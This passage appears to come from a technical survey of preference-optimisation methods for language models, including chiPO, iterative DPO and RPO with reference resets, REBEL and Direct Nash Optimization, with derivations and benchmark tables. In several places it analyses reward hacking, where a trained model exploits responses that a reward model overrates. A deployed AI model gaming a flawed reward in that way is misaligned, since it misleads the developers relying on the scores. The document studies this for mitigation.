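
"Divided by length" means the loss divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. The prompt scale added almost 9 points with this change and only 1 point without it. Khorasani and colleagues suggest this may be because differences in response length can distort the estimate of q even when the margins are equally reliable. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate was 21.6% for the full method, 17.8% without the prompt scale and 16.4% for DPO. These results are promising, but each model had only one training run and the five pilots added considerable computation, so they do not show whether the gain comes from handling uncertainty.

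### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators could avoid numerical scales by comparing two preferences. Chittepu and colleagues propose showing an annotator two pairs, each with a known winner, and asking which winner is further ahead. The pairs can come from different prompts. In the eggs example, the annotator would answer that A leads C by more than it leads B.

Their loss uses the weaker pair's implicit margin as an offset for the stronger one:

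−log σ(βΔ_strong − βΔ_weak).

The update treats the second term as a constant. Otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the model prefer the wrong response in the weaker pair. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues compute this term with a slowly changing average of recent models and limit it to between 0 and 10. The offset adjusts to the model's scale, and the annotators provide only a ranking.

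They tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B with two sources of strength labels. In the first test, they derived the labels from UltraFeedback's ratings and then discarded the ratings. In the second, they had GPT-4.1-mini label a sample of only 5,000 preferences. They used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's responses with those of a model trained with DPO.

| Method | Labels from ratings, win rate (%) | Labels from GPT-4.1-mini, win rate (%) |
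|---|---|---|
| Same offset for every pair | 54.9 | 54 |
| Rating difference as offset | 61.3 | 58 |
| DPO loss multiplied by rating difference | 53.7 | 53 |
| Strength comparisons | 62.4 | 65 |

Only the last row uses the strength labels. In the first test, strength comparisons did about as well as ratings, so the exact sizes of the margins added little beyond their order. Because the comparisons were derived from those ratings, the test could not show whether comparisons are more reliable. The second test is closer to real use and showed a larger advantage for strength comparisons, but each method was run only once, and the lead over rating offsets on length-adjusted AlpacaEval was only 12.4% to 11.8%. Neither test used human annotators.

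The results above come from pairing preferences at random, so strong preferences supply the update more often than weak ones. When the pairs were chosen so that every preference was the stronger one equally often, accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 71% to 80%, but the win rate against DPO fell to 57.8%. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the model was fitting weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones.

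Doubling every score does not change strength comparisons, but these comparisons, like selection by reward margin, still assume that strength means the same thing on different prompts.

### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

A wrong margin does more harm when the model can move far from its reference, so changing the penalty for moving is another form of protection. This penalty is separate from D, the distance between the implicit margin a and its target b, although KL divergence can serve as either. Replacing the squared distance with the KL distance changes the strength of each update, but the model is still the same when a matches b exactly. A different penalty changes the formula for a, and therefore changes that model too.

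*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula for a broad class of penalties called f-divergences. Training changes the probability of a response y by a factor u = π(y)/π_ref(y). An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over responses from the reference model, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The usual penalty has f(u) = u log u.

The objective is now the average reward minus β times the f-divergence. At the best model, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, so r(y) − βf′(u) must be the same for every response, where f′ is the slope of f. Therefore

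r(y) = βf′(u) + a constant for the prompt.

As in DPO, the constant cancels when two responses are compared, so the implicit margin becomes β[f′(u_A) − f′(u_B)]. For the usual penalty, f′(u) = log u + 1, and the margin is again βΔ.

| Penalty | f′(u), without constants | Change when u falls from 1 to 0.1 | Change when u rises from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in DPO | log u | −2.3 | 2.3 |
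| Jensen-Shannon | log(u/(1 + u)) | −1.7 | 0.6 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −1/u | −9 | 0.9 |
| χ² plus KL, as in χPO | u + log u | −3.2 | 11.3 |

The last two columns show the reward difference, in units of β, needed for each change in probability. Under KL(π_ref ‖ π), it takes a large difference to drop a response but only a small one to make it ten times more likely. The reverse is true of the combination with χ² (chi-squared).

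Wang and colleagues, who were mainly interested in variety, trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with each of the first three penalties. DPO's usual penalty gave the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied text. Jensen-Shannon gave similar variety and 66.8% accuracy. KL(π_ref ‖ π) gave the most varied text, but accuracy fell to 54.3%. These penalties help to preserve what the reference model already writes, but offer little protection against a response that the reward model overrates.

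### χPO and rarely seen responses

A χ² penalty addresses overrated responses directly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of u. A short calculation shows why χ² is a better match for the problem. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. The average error over the trained model's responses equals the average of u · e(y) over the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

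√(C × average of e(y)² over the reference model's responses),

where C is the average of u over responses from the trained model. The second factor is the error on the kind of data the reward model learned from. C measures how much that error can grow on the new model's responses, and it equals one plus twice the χ² divergence. Penalising χ² therefore penalises reliance on scores that the data do not support.

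The χ² divergence alone, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², does not fit the general formula. Its slope stays finite as u approaches zero, so the best model may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation for the reward then fails. Huang and colleagues add the ordinary KL penalty, whose slope falls without limit and keeps every probability above zero. The result is χPO, with the loss

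−log σ(β[(u_w + log u_w) − (u_l + log u_l)]),

where w and l mark the winner and the loser. Apart from a limit on the size of the implicit margin, the only change from DPO is the added u.

Two simple cases show the effect. In the first, the reference model writes two responses equally often, and one has a true reward 1 higher than the other. In the second, the reference model writes a bad response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 higher than all other responses, which have equal scores. The table gives the probability that the best model for each penalty writes the higher-scoring response.

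| Penalty | Good response, 50% before training | Overrated response, 0.01% before training |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), β = 0.1 | 99.995% | 69% |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), β = 0.46 | 90% | 0.09% |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π), β = 0.1 | 95% | 90% |
| χ² plus KL, β = 0.1 | 99.97% | 0.09% |

The usual penalty either leaves the model exposed to the rare error or makes it too cautious about the common choice. The mixed penalty handles both cases well, but when the rare response really is better, the model still writes it only 0.09% of the time.

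Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO. Compare the trained model with any other model π*, and let C* be the value of C for π*. With a suitable β and probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's average true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C* · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of pairs, R is the largest possible reward, V is the largest implicit margin and |Π| is the number of candidate models. If π* raises the probability of a response from 1% to 50%, C* is about 25. If it raises the probability from 0.01% to 50%, C* is about 2,500, and the same guarantee needs about a hundred times as many pairs. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all candidate models, so they can be weak even when the data cover the best model well.

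The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come independently from the reference model and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the candidate models include the best one under the mixed penalty and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The right β depends on C*, which a developer does not know. A β chosen without knowing C* gives a weaker bound, with C* in place of its square root. The factor e^(2R) also remains, as in other guarantees based only on labels.

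These conditions assume that some of the errors described earlier are absent. For example, if annotators consistently favour long answers, the labels already reflect the wrong reward, and χPO will learn that reward from common responses. Huang and colleagues also prove that when no set of scores can fit the preferences, no method can give a guarantee that depends only on C*.

An alternative is to add a fine-tuning term to DPO, as pessimistic DPO does. One criticism of this approach is that it has a comparable guarantee only if the set of candidate models is convex, which roughly means that any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. Language models with a fixed architecture do not meet this condition.

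Long responses create a practical difficulty for χPO because small changes in token probabilities multiply across the response. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10% more likely, u is about 190 million. χPO limits the implicit margin to between −2R and 2R, and a pair beyond the limit no longer affects training. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, a pair reaches the limit when the winner becomes about 100 times more likely and the loser's probability is unchanged. In a 200-token response, this takes a rise of only about 2.3% per token. Viano and colleagues prove that adding a χ² term to RDPO also replaces the largest C with C*, but they found that the term could make training numerically unstable.

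## What another round does when the reward model stays fixed

A second round with the same reward model adds no new evidence about what people prefer. It applies the same scoring to a language model that has already been trained on it once. The effect depends on whether the reference model changes between rounds and on how close each round comes to its exact solution.

### The algorithms

Sun and colleagues describe an iterative offline version of RPO in which the current model generates two responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the current model trains on the pairs with a margin-matching loss. The trained model then becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the next round, a change known as a reference reset.

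Answers A and C from the egg-boiling example have a reward margin of 3, so with η = 1 and β = 0.1 an exact first round raises their log-ratio gap Δ to 30. When the trained model becomes the reference, Δ returns to 0, but the target for the implicit margin is still 3. The second round raises the gap by another 30, to 60 relative to the original model.

Iterative online RPO has no dataset to regenerate between rounds, so only the reference model changes. Sun and colleagues expect the offline version to be less prone to reward hacking because it usually runs for fewer than ten rounds, which gives the model few chances to exploit the scores of its new responses.

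### What exact rounds add up to

Suppose that every round finds the best model under its penalised objective. Write π₀ for the original model, π₁ for the model after one round and so on, and read ∝ as "is proportional to". With η = 1, the formula for the best model gives

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2r(y)/β),

and after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β).

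Because T/β equals 1/(β/T), one round from the original model with a penalty weight of β/T gives the same result as T rounds at β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If β differs between rounds, the values of 1/β add up, so one round at β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten rounds at β = 1. The rule holds only if the reward is fixed, because scores that change between rounds don't add up to a multiple of one reward.

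In this example, the original model writes two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. The table gives KL divergences in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Rounds | Probability of the better response | KL from the original model | KL from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.03 |

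The last column shows the divergence that the penalty measures in each round. This divergence shrinks even as the model moves further from where it started, so β no longer limits the total distance. With enough rounds, the probability of the better response approaches 100%, and the distance from the original model approaches 0.69 nats.

If the original reference stays in place, the second round has the same objective as the first and therefore the same solution. The probability of the better response stays at 73% however many rounds follow. New responses and a new starting point can then only correct errors that earlier rounds left.

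Resetting the reference model each round also multiplies the effect of the reward model's mistakes. The original model writes the overrated response from the comparison of penalties with probability 0.01%. One exact round with β = 0.46 raises that to 0.09%, three rounds raise it to 6%, and five raise it to 84%, the same as one round with β = 0.092. A penalty that looks cautious in a single round can therefore be weak over the whole run.

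### What real rounds can add

Real training works from limited samples and usually stops before it reaches the exact solution. A further round can help with both problems.

Another round can sample responses that the first model rarely wrote. A response that it writes once in 10,000 attempts will seldom appear in a dataset with two responses per prompt, and margin matching does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the data. If the first round makes that response 20 times more likely, because it resembles others that scored well, the second round will sample it about once in 500 attempts, and the reward model can then score it directly. Training on these scores corrects the language model where it generalised wrongly from earlier ones, but it does not correct the reward model's own errors.

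Later rounds can also use new prompts. Sun and colleagues used 120,000 prompts in their first round and 100,000 new ones in the second. The third round combined 50,000 new prompts with 50,000 from the first. Any gains in their later rounds therefore reflect more data as well as new responses and a new reference model.

A reset also makes large changes easier to learn. Suppose a developer wants the gap between A and C to reach 90, either in three rounds at β = 0.1 or in one round at β = 0.033. When the gap reaches 60 in the single round, the slope of the KL-matching loss with respect to the implicit margin is only −0.07. In the three-round version, the third round starts at a gap of 60 with the implicit margin reset to zero, so the slope is −0.45. Both versions have the same exact solution, but the three-round version is much less likely to stall between 60 and 90.

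For DPO, resetting the reference can help with pairs in which the original model strongly favours the losing response. In the earlier example with starting log-odds of −50, the DPO update has almost no weight by the time the two responses become equally likely. Resetting the reference returns the weight to 0.5. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) similarly argues that updating the reference keeps the implicit margins moderate when training moves on to pairs whose preferred response is very rare under the original model.

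More generally, Huang and colleagues show in their 2026 theory of policy optimisation that ordinary gradient steps can make the best response rarer even as the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse. It can happen because plain REINFORCE updates a response in proportion to how often the model writes it.

For example, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, while another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%. The remaining 33% is spread thinly over many responses with a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.62. If each response has its own adjustable score, training changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage over the average. This product is 0.065 for the best response and 0.14 for the second-best. The second-best response's score rises so much faster that the best response loses probability, even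 though its own score rises too.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this effect is severe. The original model has a probability of at least about one in six of writing an optimal response, but this probability later becomes exponentially small in 1/√ε, where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. REINFORCE then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The result holds even with exact gradients and a KL penalty of any strength towards the original model. The penalty has to be weak to allow a near-optimal result, and a weak penalty starts to pull the model back only after the probability has fallen.

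Exact rounds do not have this problem, because multiplying by exp(r/β) never lowers the probability of the highest-scoring response. Resets let a developer stay close to the exact path, because a strong penalty makes each round a small, easy problem and the next round starts from its solution. Huang and colleagues prove that this approach needs far fewer gradient steps than training with a fixed reference. The theorem assumes that the reward is correct, so it shows that resets help with optimisation but not that they protect against reward hacking.

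Developers also use resets to rescue a run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long reinforcement learning run whose validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, suddenly dropped. In other cases, progress levelled off while the KL divergence jumped. The developers responded by resetting both the reference model and the optimiser's stored state, so the recovery cannot be credited to the new reference alone.

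### Is a reset safer than a smaller β?

Sun and colleagues argue that resetting the reference model does more than make optimisation easier. In their view, iterative online training differs from one round with a smaller β because the reference model in each round is more "quality-controlled", which makes reward hacking less likely.

The derivation contradicts this if each round is optimised exactly, because both procedures then produce the same model, which overrates the same bad responses to the same degree. A difference can only come from the steps taken during training, for example if a developer checks each round's model and resets the reference only when the model is good. Sun and colleagues did select checkpoints, but they used scores from the same judge that supplied the training rewards. Such a check can catch a failed run, but not a response that the judge overrates.

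Ackermann and colleagues tested the argument directly by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a strong reward model as the "gold" standard, both to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training an ordinary reward model and to evaluate the results. For the main runs they used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. In their setup, this variant differs from RLOO only by a constant factor and in how it applies the KL penalty, so it is closely related to online RPO with the squared distance.

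One comparison used two training runs of Pythia 1B, one with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and the other with β = 0.06 and no resets. By step 1,200 the first run had completed six rounds, which would match a single round at β = 0.05 if each had converged. The reward model used in training gave the two runs similar scores, as the derivation predicts, but the gold model gave much higher scores to the run with resets.

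The table shows win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, judged by the gold model. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β for GRPO both with and without resets.

| Model | DPO (%) | DPO with resets (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO with resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

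Resets improved GRPO by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and did not improve it for the fourth. They made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit.

They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2 in the second period, β/3 in the third and so on. This schedule has the same exact solution as resetting the reference at the end of every period. It did better than a constant β but worse than resets, so the training path affected the result even though the exact solution was the same.

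In their explanation, the reward rises quickly after a reset and the gradients are large. Once the reward levels off, the gradients shrink, and the training reward model becomes more accurate on the responses that the language model now writes. The next round starts from there. If this is right, the reference is "quality-controlled" in a useful sense, but only if each round continues well after the reward levels off. Longer rounds did give better results, but they took more compute. The supporting theory assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, so it does not strictly apply to text.

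The advantage did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. Using resets instead of a fixed reference changed the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 27.6% to 27.1% at 1.5 billion, and from 52.8% to 49.2% at 3 billion. These runs used early stopping based on win rate, which may have prevented much of the reward hacking that resets could otherwise reduce. NVIDIA's argument therefore has good support from one summarisation task with a related algorithm, but resets are not a dependable defence against a faulty reward model.

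### REBEL

*REBEL* combines the squared distance with a reset in every round. In each round, the current model writes one response to each prompt. The second response comes either from the same model or from a fixed source, such as a dataset of example answers. With m for the reward margin, the loss is

(βΔ − m)²,

where Δ is measured from the model at the start of the round. This is distilled DPO with fresh data and a moving reference.

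If every round fits the margins exactly, REBEL follows the rule for exact rounds, which is a form of mirror descent. An ordinary gradient step can be seen as balancing improvement in the objective against closeness to the current point, measured by squared distance. Mirror descent allows other measures of closeness, and here it uses the KL divergence between the old and new models. The average reward then rises in every round, and its shortfall from the best possible value is at most of order 1/T after T rounds. In the example with two responses, the shortfall shrinks faster, from 0.27 to 0.12 to 0.05. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For the 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, that logarithm is about 1,150.

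A real model cannot set each response's probability separately. Natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning method, approximates the same update for a model with parameters. It measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, not how much the parameters do. This requires inverting the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to the parameters and has one entry for each pair of them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10^19 entries.

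Approximating each log-ratio as a linear function of the parameters turns REBEL's squared loss into an ordinary least-squares problem, and solving it once gives the natural policy gradient update. REBEL instead reduces the loss with ordinary gradient steps, so it doesn't need the Fisher information matrix used in that update. The second response in each pair serves as a baseline for the first, which makes the updates less noisy, as in RLOO.

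The guarantee for imperfect rounds has two main conditions:

- **Fit.** In every round, the average squared difference between βΔ and m is at most ε. The average covers new pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, so fitting the training set alone is not enough.
- **Coverage.** The source of the second response can produce everything that a comparison model π* writes. Let C be the largest ratio of π*'s probability for a response to the source's.

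At least one of the T models then has an average reward within the order of

√(1/T) + √(C · ε)

of that of π*. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds, and more rounds do nothing for the second. If the source writes a response once in 10,000 times and π* writes it half the time, C is at least 5,000. Ignoring constants, ε must then be below 0.000002 to keep the second term under 0.1.

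The proof uses a β that grows with √T, so it describes many small updates. It also assumes that the starting model gives every response equal probability, but the same argument works for other starting models if the logarithm of the number of responses is replaced by the KL divergence from π* to the starting model. The guarantee applies only to the reward model's score, which may not reflect the quality of the responses, and it does not imply that the last model is the best one.

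When both responses come from the current model, as in the paper's language experiments, the source of responses changes every round and has to keep covering π*. The guarantee assumes that it does, but coverage collapse shows that this assumption can fail. Huang and colleagues' proof for REBEL avoids the assumption in their simplified setting by relying only on the original model's coverage.

*REBEL* argues for penalising departures from the latest model because training with approximate steps around a fixed reference can fail to converge. In the summarisation experiments, though, the method also penalised departures from the original model, π₀, by subtracting γ · log(π_t(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward model's score before each round. Here π_t is the current model, and γ was 0.05.

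This changes where exact rounds lead. Let L be the log-ratio gap of a pair relative to the original model. Each round now moves it to

L + (m − γL)/β,

which stops changing when L = m/γ. This is the solution of a single round with penalty weight γ and the original reference. In the example with two responses and β = 1, setting γ to 0.5 gives the better response 73%, 82% and 85% after three rounds, and the probability then approaches 88% instead of 100%. The reset limits the size of each step, and the extra penalty limits the total distance.

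The main results date from 2024. On the Reddit summarisation task, each round used 512 prompts, so one pass through the 117,000 prompts took about 230 rounds. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. The methods tested included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard RLHF algorithm, and an iterative form of DPO that used the same sampling and resets but only the sign of each reward difference.

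| Method | 1.4 billion parameters, win rate (%) | 2.8 billion parameters, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.9 | 28.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 |

PPO's penalty for leaving the original model also had a weight of 0.05, so PPO and REBEL would have reached the same model if trained exactly. REBEL's lead of about 3 points therefore reflects better optimisation, though its model ended slightly further from the original. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1%, level with the 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for RLOO that earlier papers reported.

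REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points over iterative DPO is evidence that using the size of the margin helped, since the two methods collected data in the same way. But REBEL was sensitive to β. At 2.8 billion parameters, its win rate was 55.5% at β = 3.3, 59.9% at 1.4, 70.2% at 1 and 62.5% at 0.5. Iterative DPO used a β of 0.05, and a different value might have narrowed the gap.

In a test with Llama 3 8B, one round covered all of UltraFeedback. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. After one round, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO on the same pairs. On Arena-Hard, the two were almost equal, at 34.5% and 34.0%. Two more rounds brought no general improvement.

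The settings in this test were far from those in the theory. The test used no extra penalty for moving away from the original model, and β was 0.000001 in the first round, 0.0001 in the second and 0.01 in the third. In the first round, even a reward margin of 0.01 gave a target Δ of 10,000, so the margins mainly set the strength of each update, as with Llama-Nemotron's settings. If each round had been solved exactly, the first would have supplied 99% of the total change in log-odds.

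## Repeated rounds with win rates instead of fixed rewards

A fixed reward model gives a response the same score in every round. Another group of methods scores each response by how often it beats the current model's responses, so the scores change whenever the model does. As in IPO, these win rates still make sense when preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Preferences that run in a circle

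If a third of users rank three new answers to one prompt, again labelled A, B and C, in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can fit this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts a tie for every pair.

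Game theory offers a different goal, the Nash equilibrium. Two models each answer the prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. The models are in equilibrium if neither could raise its win rate by changing its own answers while the other stayed the same. The rules treat both players alike, so a single model can play both sides of an equilibrium, and no opponent beats that model more than half the time. In the circle of preferences, the equilibrium model writes each answer a third of the time. A model that always wrote A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always wrote C.

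### Direct Nash optimisation in theory

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, build an algorithm (DNO) around this goal. In round t, with current model π_t, the reward of a response is its expected win rate:

r_t(y) = average of P(y beats y′) over responses y′ drawn from π_t.

The loss is the KL-matching loss with win rates in place of scores and the current model as the reference. For two responses, let m = r_t(y₁) − r_t(y₂). The loss is then

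−σ(m) log σ(βΔ) − σ(−m) log σ(−βΔ),

and its exact solution is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(r_t(y)/β).

The next round recomputes every win rate against π_{t+1}. Because this changes the reward each round, exact rounds are not equivalent to one round with a smaller β, as they would be with a fixed reward. The algorithm's output is an equal mixture of the models from all the rounds, so each answer comes from one of them chosen at random.

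The paper's main theorem covers a single round. It measures the gap between the trained model and the exact solution by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the square of this distance, averaged over prompts, is at most of the order of

C · R² · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

N is the number of pairs, and |Π| is the number of candidate models. R is a limit on how far the log-probability of any response can move in one round. C measures how large the model's errors are on responses from the exact solution and the trained model, relative to its errors on the training pairs. Sampling the pairs from the current model helps keep C small, because one round rarely changes the model completely.

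The proof uses exact win rates and assumes that the candidates include the exact solution for any model that could arise, that the limit R holds for every candidate and response, and that training finds the minimum of the loss. The theorem does not show that the rounds lead to a Nash equilibrium. For that, Rosset and colleagues rely on an earlier proof for exact rounds, and they expect the errors of each real round to add to the earlier proof's bound.

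### Following the updates

Now let the judge always side with the majority, so A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Identical answers each win half the time. If the model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their win rates are

- A: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55
- B: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35
- C: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60

B always beats C, but C has the higher reward because half of the model's answers are A, and C beats A. The first round therefore raises C relative to B. The table shows exact rounds with β = 0.25.

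| Round | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Win rate against previous model (%) | Win rate against original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | – | – |
| 1 | 57 | 15 | 28 | 53 | 53 |
| 2 | 38 | 7 | 55 | 58 | 56 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 80 | 60 | 57 |
| 4 | 2 | 26 | 71 | 60 | 53 |
| 5 | 1 | 70 | 29 | 70 | 42 |
| 6 | 1 | 93 | 5 | 62 | 37 |
| 7 | 6 | 94 | 1 | 54 | 36 |
| 8 | 30 | 70 | 0.1 | 62 | 41 |

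The most common answer changes from A to C to B, then back to A in round 9, with 76%. The swings also widen. B falls to 7% in its worst round, A to 0.6%, and C to 0.1% by round 8 and lower in round 9.

Every model in the table beats the one before it. Rosset and colleagues prove that this always happens with exact rounds, and call it monotonic improvement. The exact solution maximises its win rate against π_t minus β · KL(π ‖ π_t). Keeping π_t would score 0.5, so the solution scores at least that. Its win rate against π_t is therefore at least 0.5 + β · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). But when preferences are circular, a chain of such wins can lead to a worse model. After seven straight wins, the model beats the original only 36% of the time.

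An equal mixture of the nine models in the table is harder to beat than the round-8 model alone. The mixture writes A 22% of the time, B 46% and C 32%, and no answer beats it more than 57% of the time, whereas always writing A would beat the round-8 model 85% of the time. The convergence proof applies to the mixture and relies on many small updates. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that deploying such a mixture is unrealistic.

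### The practical algorithm

An exact win rate would require the preference probability for every possible opponent. The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues ran replaces it with a few samples and uses the ordinary DPO loss. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo supplied a sixth.
2. GPT-4-Turbo read all six together and scored each on a six-point scale.
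3. A response could be the winner of a pair only if it scored 5 or 6. The loser had to score at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the winner came from the model in training.
4. The model trained on these pairs with DPO, using its state at the start of the round as the reference.

Each round also reused some earlier pairs, with at most 30% of the training pairs coming from the previous round and 15% from the one before.

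The filter is meant to justify replacing the soft-label loss with DPO's. The difference m between two win rates cannot exceed 1, so the soft label σ(m) cannot exceed 73%, whereas DPO's label is 100%. Multiplying the win rates and β by the same constant leaves the exact solution unchanged but brings the soft label closer to 100%. If the filter leaves only pairs with wide margins, a moderate constant is enough to bring every label close to 100%. DPO then treats all the remaining pairs alike, so the practical algorithm uses margins to choose data and not as training targets.

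The experiment also leaves out circular preferences, the feature that motivated the theory. The judge gave each response a single score, and scores for the same prompt cannot form a circle. The experiment therefore tests a carefully filtered form of iterative DPO and provides little evidence of how the method handles circular preferences.

### Results from 2024

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. In their largest run, each of six rounds used about 100,000 new prompts. The AlpacaEval columns give win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge.

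| Round | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 6.88 | 1,174 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 6.53 | 2,795 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 7.42 | 2,782 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 21.8 | 7.21 | 2,539 |
| 4 | 29.1 | 22.9 | 7.24 | 3,033 |
| 5 | 35.0 | 32.1 | 6.75 | 2,856 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 33.1 | 6.97 | 2,683 |

The final length-adjusted win rate was a record for a model of this size at the time. The first round mostly made the answers longer, and the length-adjusted win rate fell. Later rounds raised it, but each used new prompts, so part of the gain may come from more data. The MT-Bench score peaked in round 2 and ended almost where it began. GPT-4-Turbo wrote example answers, labelled the training data, served as the opponent and judged the result, so the model may partly have learned to match GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

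A smaller experiment divided the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts among three rounds and compared several ways of using them.

| Training on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DNO, three rounds | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| DNO, only pairs that GPT-4-Turbo's answer won | 19.2 | 21.6 |
| All DNO pairs pooled, one pass from the original model | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Offline DPO, four passes | 18.2 | 19.5 |
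| SPIN, three rounds | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on good answers | 8.0 | 11.6 |

SPIN uses no judge and assumes that GPT-4-Turbo's answer is always better than the model's. This assumption became less accurate with training. By the third round, the trained model's answer had beaten GPT-4-Turbo's in 64% of DNO's new pairs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that a model must be able to learn from its own wins over the stronger model. The raw win rates support this, but most of the 5.8-point advantage over the restricted version disappears after adjusting for length.

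The pooled run trained on the pairs from all three rounds in a single pass. Training on the same pairs in sequence, with a new reference model each round, gave an AlpacaEval win rate almost 7 points higher. The pooled run scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.70 to 7.48, but that benchmark has only 80 questions. Over the three rounds of DNO, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average of six reasoning and knowledge tests rose slightly.

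### Online IPO as self-play

IPO's offline loss maximises a win rate against whatever model produced the dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, draw both responses from the current model at every step instead, while keeping the original reference. They prove that the gradient of this online loss is zero exactly when

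π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(win rate of y against π / τ).

The trained model π appears on both sides, so it must be the best response to itself. This makes it the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoff is its win rate, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus τ times its opponent's.

In self-play, a model takes gradient steps to improve its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Online IPO's average step also points in this direction. Each response is equally likely to be first or second in a pair, and P(y beats y′) = 1 − P(y′ beats y), so averaging the pairwise targets leaves only each response's win rate against the current model. Online IPO's steps can also be less noisy because it adjusts both responses in a pair.

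Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD) is an earlier method for finding the same kind of equilibrium. It draws the opponent's responses from a blend of the current model and the reference, with probabilities proportional to π^(1−κ) · π_ref^κ. Online IPO matches Nash-MD with κ = 0, which has no blending. The result identifies where training can stop and which way it moves on average, but does not prove that training reaches a stopping point.

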